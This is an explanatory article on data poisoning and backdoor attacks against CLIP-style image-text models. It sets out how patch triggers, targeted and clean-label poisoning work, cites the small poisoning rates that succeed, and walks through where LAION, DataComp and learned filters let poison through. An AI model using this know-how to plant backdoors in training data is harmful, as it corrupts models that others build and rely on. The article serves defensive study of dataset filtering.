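# Why poisoned image-text pairs pass CLIP-score filters

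## Image-text training data and how it can be poisoned

Models that connect pictures with language learn from image-text pairs, each consisting of a picture from the web and the caption or other text that appeared beside it. Collectors gather hundreds of millions of these pairs, too many to check by hand, so they rely on automatic filters to remove bad ones. A common filter scores how well each caption fits its picture and drops the pairs that score low. In data poisoning, an attacker who can add pairs to the collection, or alter pairs already there, can teach the model a false association. The filter usually removes pairs with plainly wrong captions, but poisoned pairs often remain if the caption fits the picture or the picture changes after scoring.

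The best-known model of this type is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs from public web sources, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Dataset builders also use trained CLIP models to score pairs in their filters.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. Training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its own caption get embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how nearly:

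$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Dividing by the two vectors' lengths makes the value depend only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A pair's CLIP score is this value for its image embedding and text embedding.

Training runs in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N × N combinations of a picture with a caption, and only N of them are real. Radford's team used batches of 32,768, which gives about a billion combinations each time. The model has to pick out the real ones, and the contrastive loss is the penalty for doing this badly. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, give it in a form equivalent to this, where $s_{jk}$ is the cosine similarity of picture j and caption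 k:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}$$

The left half of the loss covers the pictures. For picture j, the numerator is its similarity to its own caption, and the denominator is the sum of its similarities to every caption in the batch. The fraction is therefore the probability the model assigns to the correct caption. Its negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The right half does the same for each caption, comparing it with the pictures in the batch. The loss falls as real pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

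The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, which sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. Radford's team let the model learn it, starting from 0.07. At that value, a combination whose similarity is 0.1 higher gets about four times the weight.

In an invented example, a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.07. A photo of a deer has similarity 0.30 to its own caption and 0.10 to each of the other two. The fraction is 0.90, and the penalty, its negative logarithm, is 0.11. If an attacker replaces the deer caption with "a photo of a banana", and the photo now has similarity 0.10 to all three captions, the fraction drops to one third and the penalty rises tenfold to 1.10. Training then adjusts the model strongly to reduce that penalty.

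One odd pair would do little harm to the model. But suppose the attacker plants a few hundred photos of unrelated things, each with a banana caption and the same small black-and-white patch in the corner. The encoder can lower the penalty on all these pairs at once by learning to place any image with the patch closer to the banana captions, which is easier than memorising each photo separately. Honest pairs don't counteract this change because the patch appears only in the planted photos. Features such as grass and fur, however, appear in millions of honest pairs, whose captions keep them associated with the right words.

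In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) found that the embeddings of two ordinary, randomly chosen pictures had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in their model. After they poisoned 0.01% of the training set, the similarity between any two pictures with the backdoor patch was about 0.78. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) says more generally that the attack changes both the geometry of the embedding space and the decisions a classifier later makes in it.

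The attacker needs the picture's embedding to move, but the loss also falls if the text encoder moves the banana caption towards the deer and leaves the picture where it was. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions that all mention the target, so that moving the embedding of the patched picture is simpler than moving the embedding of every caption.

### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and the caption

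The patch attack is a backdoor: learned behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is in the input. The trigger here is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers about half a percent of a picture of 224 by 224, and the target is "banana". Huang's team write the insertion of a trigger Δ into a picture x as

$$x' = m\odot\Delta + (1-m)\odot x$$

where m is a mask and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the patch, m is 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Values in between give a faint overlay on the whole picture, and some attacks use that instead. Without the trigger the model behaves as usual. None of the models that Carlini and Terzis poisoned had a significantly lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so a routine accuracy check would have raised no alarm.

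Targeted poisoning uses no trigger. The attacker chooses one input, such as a particular photo of a dog, and adds copies of it to the training data with various captions about bananas. The trained model then classifies that photo as a banana but still classifies other dogs correctly. An attacker can also target a whole concept the same way.

For a filter that compares captions with pictures, the more important difference is whether the caption matches the picture. A deer with a patch and the caption "a photo of a banana" is mismatched poison, and so is the dog with its banana captions. A person would notice the mismatch, and a CLIP score has a fair chance of revealing it too. The attacker can instead find photos whose captions already contain "banana" and stamp the patch on them, which leaves the captions as accurate as before. The result is consistent poison, and this form of it, the best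 known, is called the clean-label attack.

The encoder learns to link the patch to the caption less efficiently from consistent poison. The photo actually shows bananas, so the encoder can match it to its caption without the patch, and the patch accounts for only part of what it learns. The attacker should therefore need more pairs, and the experiments confirm this.

### How little poison is enough

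Carlini and Terzis were the first to study these attacks on models that learn from image-text pairs. They trained CLIP models on two sets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with 3 million pairs, and a subset of YFCC with 15 million. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

Carlini and Terzis tested the models by zero-shot classification on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. In this method, the tester embeds one sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and assigns the picture to the class whose sentence is most similar. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this is the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. For targeted poisoning, they trained 32 models and counted how many misclassified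 the chosen picture. They also trained 32 models for each backdoor setting, which took roughly 10,000 hours of GPU time.

Huang's team later repeated the patch attack with "banana" as the target. Many web links in CC3M no longer worked by then, so they could collect only 2.3 million pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, they needed 230 poisoned pairs. The attack success rate was 100% with a ResNet-50. They also tried ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image encoder, and a clean-label version of the attack.

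| Attack | Source | Pairs in training set | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, mismatched | Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% |
| Targeted, mismatched | Carlini and Terzis | 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Patch, mismatched | Carlini and Terzis | 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Patch, mismatched, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 230 | 0.01% | 100% |
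| Patch, mismatched, ViT-B/16 | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 2,300 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Patch, clean-label, ResNet-50 | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | about 1,600 | 0.07% | 95.0% |
| Patch, clean-label, ViT-B/16 | Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | about 1,600 | 0.07% | 19.0% |

Earlier backdoor attacks on ordinary image classifiers needed about 1% of the training data, a hundred times the share needed for the patch attack on CLIP.

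The gap between 50% and 100% at the same poisoning rate probably comes partly from the captions. For their backdoors, Carlini and Terzis took captions from the training set that mention the target. Huang's team used ready-made sentences like those in the zero-shot test, which ties the patch to the wording of the test. The optimiser and other training settings also differed. Judging by the computing time they report, Huang's team seems to have trained one model per setting, so small differences between their figures mean little. The main result holds on other data. The patch at 0.01% reached 100% on the larger CC12M set and 96.9% on RedCaps, and the clean-label attack at 0.07% stayed above 90% on both.

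The clean-label rows matter most for filtering. On a ResNet-50, the attack with truthful captions uses about seven times as many poisoned pairs and still works almost every time. On ViT-B/16, it mostly fails at that rate. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine published attacks at a much higher poisoning rate, 0.5%. Without any defence, the "label-consistent" attack succeeded 83.58% of the time, compared with an average of 80.37% across all nine. Attacks with truthful captions therefore need more poisoned pairs but are still practical.

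Enlarging a dataset protects against poisoning less than the falling percentage of poisoned pairs would imply. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the training set from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, and the backdoor was about equally strong throughout. With only 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong until the set reached about a million pairs and then weakened. Within this range, the attack depended more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share of the dataset. This may not hold for datasets of billions of pairs, but it means that 0.01% of a very large dataset may overstate how many pairs an attacker needs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. Image encoders with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while those with 30 million did so reliably.

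In all of these experiments, the attacker could choose the picture and, where needed, the caption. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested an attacker who controls only the picture. It used LAION-400M, a public list of some 400 million captions and image addresses. The list fixes the captions, but the pictures stay on their original sites, so someone who takes over a site (by buying its expired domain, for example) can change its pictures but not their captions. The researchers looked for captions that already named the class they wanted, replaced 1,000 of the pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own local copy, and trained a model on it. The model put the chosen test image in the attacker's class in 60% of attempts. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the evidence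 for the threat comes from experiments like these.

### Counting what a filter catches

Judging a filter takes some vocabulary from statistics. Suppose a filter runs over the 2.3 million pairs of Huang's team, 230 of them poisoned, with these invented results:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 207 | 23 | 230 |
| Clean pairs | 229,977 | 2,069,793 | 2,299,770 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate or detection rate, is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter removes, here 207 of 230, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that the filter removes, here 10%. Because poisoned pairs are so rare, more than 99.9% of the pairs this filter removes are clean.

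An attack may still succeed after a filter with 90% recall has been applied. The 23 poisoned pairs left in the data may be too few for a patch backdoor, but Carlini and Terzis got a targeted attack to work with three. Checking whether the attack still works requires training a model on the data the filter kept and measuring the attack success rate.

A stricter filter threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned pair as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

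A filter with a high AUROC may still have to discard much of the clean data to catch every poisoned pair. If 99 of 100 poisoned pairs look more suspicious than every clean pair and the last one ranks exactly in the middle of the clean pairs, the AUROC is 0.995, but catching that last pair would mean discarding half of the clean data. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at a fixed recall. Huang and colleagues fix the recall at 95%, and Chen and colleagues fix it at 100%, where a single well-hidden pair can determine the result.

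## How web-scale image-text datasets are filtered

The best public accounts of filtering come from people who built open datasets. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu et al., 2021) describes the first public dataset large enough to train a model like CLIP. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont et al., 2022) describes one about fourteen times larger. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco et al., 2023) introduces a pool of 12.8 billion pairs on which researchers can compare filters.

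All three projects start from the same web archive and use similar steps. To see what each step can detect, suppose an attacker posts the patched deer photo with its banana caption on their own web page.

### From web page to candidate pair

Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008, publishes a new snapshot about once a month. By 2022 a snapshot held about 300 tebibytes from some 3 billion pages. Dataset builders read only the snapshot's metadata files, where they find the HTML image tags and copy each picture's address and alt text. Alt text is what a browser shows or a screen reader reads aloud in place of the picture. Builders skip pictures without alt text because a pair needs a caption.

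Web authors write alt text for other purposes, so much of it is useless as a description. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) lists "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018" among the captions in its pool, and Gadre's team found a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". Most of the later steps are meant to remove captions like these, whereas the attacker's caption is a well-formed English phrase.

A language detector then sorts the captions into English, another language and no clear language, in order to find those that an English text encoder would represent badly. *T-MARS* (2023), a paper on filtering, notes that LAION-400M dropped the non-English captions. LAION-5B kept all three groups, and its captions with no clear language were largely names of products and places.

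Next, the builders download the pictures. For LAION-5B, they used about 300 small cloud machines, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. This step removes the many pairs whose links are dead. Gadre's team tried about 40 billion addresses and obtained 16.8 billion pictures. The attacker's deer picture downloads successfully because the attacker's site is online.

### Size rules, duplicates and unsafe content

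For both LAION datasets, the builders dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, which removed icons, blank images and captions too short to mean much. For LAION-5B they also removed very large images and "potentially malicious" ones, which probably means files that could harm the computer opening them. Gadre and colleagues tested stricter rules. The caption had to be in English, with more than two words and more than five characters. The image's shorter side had to exceed 200 pixels, and its longer side had to be less than three times the shorter. These rules kept 30 million of 128 million pairs.

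Duplicates waste computing time and give a few pictures too much weight in training. The LAION-400M builders dropped repeats using a Bloom filter, a compact record of the addresses and alt texts they had already seen. Gadre's team also removed repeated combinations of address and text, but they note that the same picture and caption survive if they appear at two addresses. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), a study of filters for the DataComp pool, compares the pictures themselves, but it removes a pair only if both picture and caption are duplicates. A targeted poisoning attack that gives copies of one dog photo different banana captions would pass all of these checks if each copy had its own address.

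Safety filters detect pornography, abuse and other harmful content. The LAION-5B builders used CLIP embeddings to remove illegal material but only tagged other harmful content, so that users could decide whether to exclude it. Their detector flagged about 3% of the images as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work. Gadre's team discarded such pairs. They ran a text classifier that scores captions in seven categories, including insults, threats and sexual content, and dropped a pair if any score exceeded 0.1. A second classifier checked the image embeddings, and together the two removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs.

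Finally, Gadre's team removed near-copies of the pictures in their own test sets, since a model that has trained on the test pictures gets an inflated result. Their counts show how much had gone before any comparison of picture and caption:

| Stage of the DataComp pool | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Distinct combinations of image address and alt text | 88 billion |
| Downloads attempted | about 40 billion |
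| Downloads that succeeded | 16.8 billion |
| After removal of unsafe text and images | 13.6 billion |
| After removal of near-copies of test images | 13.1 billion |
| Random sample released as CommonPool | 12.8 billion |

The deer photo and its caption would very likely still be in the pool. Both are ordinary, and every step so far has either checked images or text alone or looked for repeats.

### The CLIP-score step

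The next step compares picture and caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of what this kind of filtering excludes, describes it as the main filtering step for both LAION and DataComp. It targets captions that don't describe their picture, such as the bicycle's file name. As an algorithm it is short:

```
Input: pool of pairs (x, t), image encoder f,
       text encoder g, threshold c

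for each pair (x, t) in the pool:
    u = f(x)                      # image embedding
    v = g(t)                      # text embedding
    s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)       # CLIP score
    if s >= c:  keep (x, t) and store s
    else:       discard (x, t)
```

The encoders f and g come from a pretrained CLIP model and don't change during filtering. LAION used OpenAI's ViT-B/32. In these names, the letter gives the size of the image encoder (B for base, L for large), and the number gives the width in pixels of the square patches it divides an image into.

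The filter evaluates each pair separately. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose et al., 2023) restricts itself to filters of this kind because many machines can then work through a pool in parallel. As a result, the filter cannot detect patterns across pairs. If 300 unrelated photos all have the same patch in the corner and captions that mention bananas, the filter evaluates each pair without taking the repetition into account.

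The primary papers give these rules and counts:

| Dataset | Scoring model | Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/32 | score of at least 0.3 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B, English | ViT-B/32 | score of at least 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, other or no clear language | multilingual ViT-B/32 | score of at least 0.26 | 3.53 billion |
| DataComp baseline | ViT-L/14 | highest-scoring 30% | 3.8 billion |

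The LAION-400M builders chose a CLIP-score cutoff of 0.3 after inspecting examples by eye. *T-MARS* reports it as 0.281, possibly through confusion with the later LAION-5B. CLIP-score filtering removed around 90% of the roughly 50 billion candidates for LAION-5B, far more than the safety filters removed from the DataComp pool. Any poisoned pair has to pass this filter, although nobody designed it with attackers in mind.

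### A fixed threshold and a fixed share

LAION compares each pair's CLIP score with an absolute threshold, regardless of what else the crawl contains, so a messier crawl produces a smaller dataset. The DataComp baseline instead ranks the whole pool and keeps the top 30%. The size of the result is therefore known in advance, but the cut-off moves with the quality of the pool. This rule discards good pairs from a very clean pool and admits bad ones from a very dirty pool.

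Gadre's team worked out which threshold corresponds to which share of their pool:

| Share of pool kept | Threshold, ViT-B/32 | Threshold, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |

How strict a threshold is depends on the scoring model. A cut at 0.3 keeps a fifth of this pool with ViT-B/32 and slightly less than a tenth with ViT-L/14. The scores also lie close together. With ViT-B/32, raising the threshold from 0.281 to 0.300 discards a third of the pairs that passed at 0.281, so a small change in a pair's score can decide whether it is kept.

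Both rules set only a minimum score. Gadre's team also tried removing the pairs with the top 1%, 2% or 5% of scores. Average accuracy rose by at most half a point on their smallest pool and fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points on the next larger one, and they kept the simpler rule. A poisoned pair whose caption fits its picture unusually well therefore passes this filter.

### Release as a list of links

The pairs that pass the filters are published as a table without the images. Each row of LAION-5B contains an identifier, the image's URL, caption, height, width and CLIP score, and the outputs of the detectors for unsafe content and watermarks. Carlini and colleagues give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing datasets this way. Anyone who wants to train a model downloads the images again. The LAION team wrote a tool that downloads 100 million images in 20 hours on one machine,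 so downloading all of LAION-400M takes three or four days.

Each CLIP score in the table was computed from the image the dataset's builders downloaded, and the image at that URL may have changed since. Gadre's team therefore publishes a SHA-256 hash, or fingerprint, of each image so that later users can check that the file is still the same.

### How researchers judge a filter

Filters were hard to compare before DataComp (Gadre et al.) because every group used its own crawl, model and training budget. DataComp standardises all three. Participants receive a pool of image-text pairs and submit a list of the pairs to keep. The organisers' code trains a CLIP model on those pairs with a fixed compute budget and tests it on 38 tasks, most of them zero-shot classification. The pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and a training run takes from 4 to about 40,000 GPU hours. Training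 repeats the pairs in smaller submissions more often, so the total number of examples seen stays the same.

The choice of 30% comes from comparing models trained on subsets of different sizes. With random subsets, more data was always better. But when the subsets contained only the pairs with the highest CLIP scores, models improved as the subset shrank to about 30% of the pool, then got worse as it shrank further.

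DataComp's best filter combines a CLIP-score threshold with a condition on the images alone. It groups the pool's image embeddings into 100,000 clusters, finds the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image, and keeps the images in those clusters. The pairs that also rank in the top 30% by CLIP score form DataComp-1B, which has 1.4 billion pairs. The image condition is little obstacle to an attacker who wants to plant a banana backdoor, because banana is an ImageNet class and a photo of bananas probably falls in one of the chosen clusters.

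The 38 tasks include recognising flowers, satellite images, traffic signs and house numbers, but none involves a trigger or a planted pair. The backdoored models of Carlini and Terzis performed normally on ordinary pictures, so a dataset that produces a working backdoor could rank first. The procedure penalises a filter for letting poison through only if the poison also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

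### Filters trained to choose useful data

A CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it filters data. Fang's team tested this by filtering the same pool with a range of CLIP models, training a new model on each result and comparing the new models' accuracies. One filter was about 30% worse on ImageNet than OpenAI's models but selected data just as well.

"Data Filtering Networks" found that a filter's performance depends heavily on the quality of its own training data, and that including even a small portion of unfiltered web data sharply reduces it. The paper's filter is therefore a ViT-B/32 trained on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked, then fine-tuned on three smaller, carefully labelled datasets. The paper calls such a model a data filtering network. It still scores pairs by cosine similarity, so filtering follows the algorithm above, but with different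 encoders and a fixed 15% of pairs kept. The roughly 1.9 billion pairs it selected from the DataComp pool form the dataset DFN-2B.

With the same model and the same training budget, the filters compare as follows:

| Filter on the 12.8-billion pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 0.636 |
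| Top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 0.663 |
| DFN-2B | about 1.9 billion | 81.4% | 0.669 |

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a filter needs to compare picture and caption at all, by training classifiers to tell pictures in a good dataset from ordinary web pictures. Training on an unfiltered pool of 128 million pairs gave 17.6% ImageNet accuracy. Filtering the pool with the picture-only classifiers raised this to between 20.3% and 26.6%, and filtering it with a CLIP model trained on the 12 million pairs of CC12M raised it to 28.9%. Agreement between picture and caption is evidently a useful signal for accuracy, which helps to explain why developers keep relying on it. Fang's team nevertheless describe alignment as a weak proxy for the quality of the dataset as a whole, which is what they would like to optimise.

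### Balancing captions against a list of concepts

OpenAI built the original CLIP dataset without CLIP scores because the model that computes them didn't exist yet. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The cap keeps the most common subjects from dominating the dataset.

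Xu and colleagues reconstructed this procedure in 2023 under the name MetaCLIP, and their models did better than OpenAI's originals. Fang's team credit them with showing that keyword matching and balancing are enough to build a good dataset. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes the balancing as resampling, which brings the distribution of keywords closer to uniform. *MicroCLIP* (2026), which applies the method to microscope images, writes it as a probability of keeping a pair:

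$$p_{\text{keep}}(e)=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{n(e)}\right)$$

Here n(e) is the number of pairs that match concept e, and τ is the cap (unrelated to the temperature in CLIP's loss). If a concept has fewer matches than the cap, every pair stays. If it has ten times as many matches as the cap, each pair has a one in ten chance of staying.

The rule only thins out common concepts and never repeats rare ones, which may be important for training. Gadre's team tried to balance a pool by drawing equal numbers of images for each of about 1,200 kinds of object, which meant repeating images of the rare ones many times. Training broke down, and ImageNet accuracy fell to 3.8%, compared with 17.6% with no filtering. They suspect that batches contained several copies of the same pair, so the loss pushed an image away from its own caption.

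Keyword balancing uses only the captions. A picture of a deer captioned as a banana is as likely to be kept as a real picture of a banana, so the developer needs a separate check to catch even the crudest mismatches. But balancing can reduce the number of poisoned pairs. Suppose a million captions in the pool mention bananas, an attacker planted 300 of them, and the cap is 20,000 per keyword. Each pair has a 2% chance of being kept, so about six poisoned pairs remain. If the attacker instead picks a rare bird with 5,000 captions, which is below the cap, all 300 are kept. Since the attacks of Carlini and Terzis depended more on the number of poisoned pairs than on their share, balancing should give some protection to common concepts but none to rare ones. This arithmetic assumes that each caption counts towards a single keyword. In MetaCLIP a caption can match several, so an attacker could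 probably raise a pair's chance of being kept by adding a rare word to its caption.

*DINOv2 Meets Text* criticises the method on different grounds, arguing that balanced captions don't guarantee balanced images because the two often don't match. It therefore clusters the images as well and samples from the clusters. In 2025, Chuang and colleagues published a successor to MetaCLIP, *MetaCLIP 2*, which they describe in the title as a "worldwide scaling recipe".

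### Learned and combined scores

Newer methods try to measure a pair's usefulness for training more directly. In FLYT, the method that Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, introduce, a scoring model learns from its effect on a second CLIP model, the reference model. One round goes like this:

1. The scoring model gives each pair i in a batch a score $s_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
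2. The reference model takes one training step on the batch, in which pairs with larger weights count for more.
3. The updated reference model processes examples from a task that matters, such as labelled ImageNet training pictures, and this gives a downstream loss.
4. The scoring model changes its scores in the direction that would have made the downstream loss smaller.

A simplified version shows which pairs gain weight. Suppose each pair contributes its own loss $\ell_i$, and the reference model with parameters θ takes a plain gradient step of size η:

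$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{down}}(\theta')}{\partial w_i}=-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{down}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla\ell_i(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the derivative is negative, and giving the pair more weight lowers the downstream loss. So a pair scores well if learning from it also helps with the downstream task. (In the real method the pairs in a batch also act as wrong answers for one another, so their losses are not separate.)

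This criterion probably works against the deer with its banana caption, which teaches the model something false about deer. But a genuine photo of bananas with a patch in the corner helps the model recognise bananas, and the harm never appears in the downstream loss because the ImageNet pictures don't contain the patch. By this reasoning, FLYT would tend to score such clean-label poison as highly as any other good picture of bananas.

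On the 128-million pool, FLYT alone reached 31.6% ImageNet accuracy, about the same as the best simple baseline. Shechter and Carmon then used the same training procedure to combine 12 existing scores into a weighted sum, which reached 35.9%. When they retested the data filtering network trained on private data, it reached 36.7%.

Shechter and Carmon's last addition changes how often each pair appears. Most filters keep the top 15 to 20% of pairs, and training uses each of them five to seven times. Shechter and Carmon instead draw pairs at random according to their scores and subtract a small penalty from a pair's score after each draw. With a penalty of 0.15, each draw multiplies the pair's relative chance of being drawn again by about 0.86. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 40.1%, but the average over all 38 tasks hardly moved (from 0.371 to 0.375) and retrieval got worse. Some pairs appeared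 up to 56 times. Training would also repeat a poisoned pair that scored as high as these, so the attacker would need to plant fewer pairs.

Wu and colleagues' Mixture-of-Scores (2025) belongs to the same family. In *TraceGuard*, a paper on detecting poison, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) discuss it with FLYT as methods that combine quality estimates or learn from downstream usefulness. They observe that quality and malicious influence on training "are different targets".

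Other developers have replaced the CLIP score with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture and accompanying text. *Trust the Model* (2025) uses a compact one to rate how well each caption matches its picture, from 1 to 10. On 4,994 pairs from CC12M, these ratings correlated positively with CLIP scores. The paper treats this as evidence in the model's favour, but the correlation also suggests that the two methods would often make the same decision about a poisoned pair.

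A vision-language model can also rewrite captions, as in *HQ-CLIP* (2025), where the caption "Claude Monet, Water Lilies, 1897-1899" becomes a full description of the painting. In principle, this stops an attacker from controlling the text, but part of a false caption might survive if the rewriting model receives the original caption along with the image. Developers have a reason to include the original, because models trained on the new descriptions were more accurate on ImageNet when it was included (40.2%) than when it was not (37.6%).

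### What developers disclose

The open datasets come with rules, thresholds and often code, but commercial developers have published much less. OpenAI released the CLIP models but not the 400 million pairs used to train them. Schuhmann and colleagues list two other private datasets of the period, ALIGN with 1.8 billion pairs and BASIC with 6.6 billion. The 357 million checked pairs used to train Fang's best filter are also private, although Fang's team released DFN-2B and used public data to train another filter, which filtered as well as OpenAI's model.

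Recent papers on image generators describe their data filtering in varying detail. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model scores each image from 0 to 100 on several qualities, including how closely it follows its text. The developers discard images that score below 60 on following the text, then keep the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score, a cutoff of about 74. *WeLM-Image* (2026) starts from about 5 billion images from internal, web, public and licensed sources. Its developers check resolution and blur, remove duplicates and unsafe content, and rate aesthetics with an internal model.

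These descriptions concern content quality and safety. A company may well also check for poison and keep those checks secret, since publishing them would help an attacker. Outsiders can test how LAION's rule handles a poisoned pair because the scoring model and threshold are both public, but they can't repeat the test on a private pipeline.

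## What a similarity threshold measures and the errors it makes

This invented example has four image-text pairs and a similarity threshold of 0.28, which LAION used for English captions. An attacker planted two of the pairs to make a model classify any picture with a small patch in the corner as a banana.

| Picture | Caption | Type of pair | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas in a bowl | "ripe bananas in a blue bowl" | Clean | 0.31 | Kept |
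| Bananas on a market stall | "Saturday, part 2" | Clean, poor alt text | 0.15 | Discarded |
| Deer, with the patch | "a photo of a banana" | Mismatched poison | 0.17 | Discarded |
| Bananas on a table, with the patch | "a bunch of bananas on a kitchen table" | Consistent poison | 0.33 | Kept |

The filter discards a clean photo of bananas and keeps one of the two poisoned pairs. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this. Lowering it enough to keep the banana photo would also keep the poisoned deer pair, and raising it enough to remove both poisoned pairs would also remove both clean ones.

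Captions like the market stall's are common. *Who's in and who's out?* cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, which found that 10.9% of images with alt text had a non-descriptive label, such as "blank". Many site owners also write alt text to rank higher in search engines. Low scores therefore come mostly from careless or commercial captions, so a low score is weak evidence of an attack.

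### One pair at a time

The CLIP score can detect the mismatch between image and caption in the deer pair. The photo of bananas on a table matches its caption, so the score can't detect the danger, which comes from something outside the pair.

Suppose a food blogger had posted that photo, and the patch was her logo. That one pair would almost certainly teach a model nothing harmful. But if an attacker posts 1,600 such pairs, about as many as Huang's team used in their clean-label attack, the model may learn a backdoor. The score is 0.33 in both cases. Better encoders wouldn't help, because the cases differ only in who supplied the pair and how often the patch recurs in the dataset.

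A CLIP score doesn't measure a pair's effect on training. Li and colleagues argue that similarity shows how plausible a pair is, whereas an attack depends on the combined effect of all the poisoned pairs. In their analysis, this effect grows as more pairs share the attacker's pattern and as their gradients, the changes each pair makes to the model, align more closely. Poisoned pairs can therefore reinforce one another even when each has an ordinary score.

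### Known distortions of the score

The score is also an imperfect measure of agreement within a pair. The best-documented distortion is that pictures score higher when they contain the words of their caption. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion pictures from the English part of LAION-5B and found writing in 54.6% of them. They then erased the writing, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels and scored the pictures again with ViT-B/32. As a control, they erased areas of similar shape elsewhere in the pictures.

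| Pictures that contain writing | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.3358 |
| Other areas erased | 0.3260 |
| All writing erased | 0.2974 |

Lettering could dominate the score even when it wasn't large. Erasing the lettering lowered the score by about 0.029 more than the control did. In the DataComp pool, a drop of that size, from 0.326 to 0.297, would move a pair from roughly the top 10% to just outside the top 20%.

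*T-MARS* sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text in the image related to the caption, as with many book covers. In another 3.7%, the image and caption were unrelated, although the pairs had passed LAION's filter. *T-MARS* attributes these mostly to missing image links, so some of the images may have disappeared after the pairs were scored.

An attacker could presumably use this preference to raise the score of a mismatched pair by printing "banana" on the deer photo. As countermeasures, *T-MARS* masks the writing before scoring, and *The Devil is in the Details* flips the picture left to right, which makes writing harder to read. Some pairs with extremely high CLIP scores get low scores after flipping.

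Certain captions also score well with almost any picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, found this for captions that contain the word "image" or "photo". Very plain pictures similarly match many words, such as "white", "empty" or "circle". *The Devil is in the Details* gives a real example, a picture captioned "Steam user avatar image". The pair scored 0.274 even after flipping, while BLIP, a second model that scores whether a caption belongs to a picture, gave it only 0.001.

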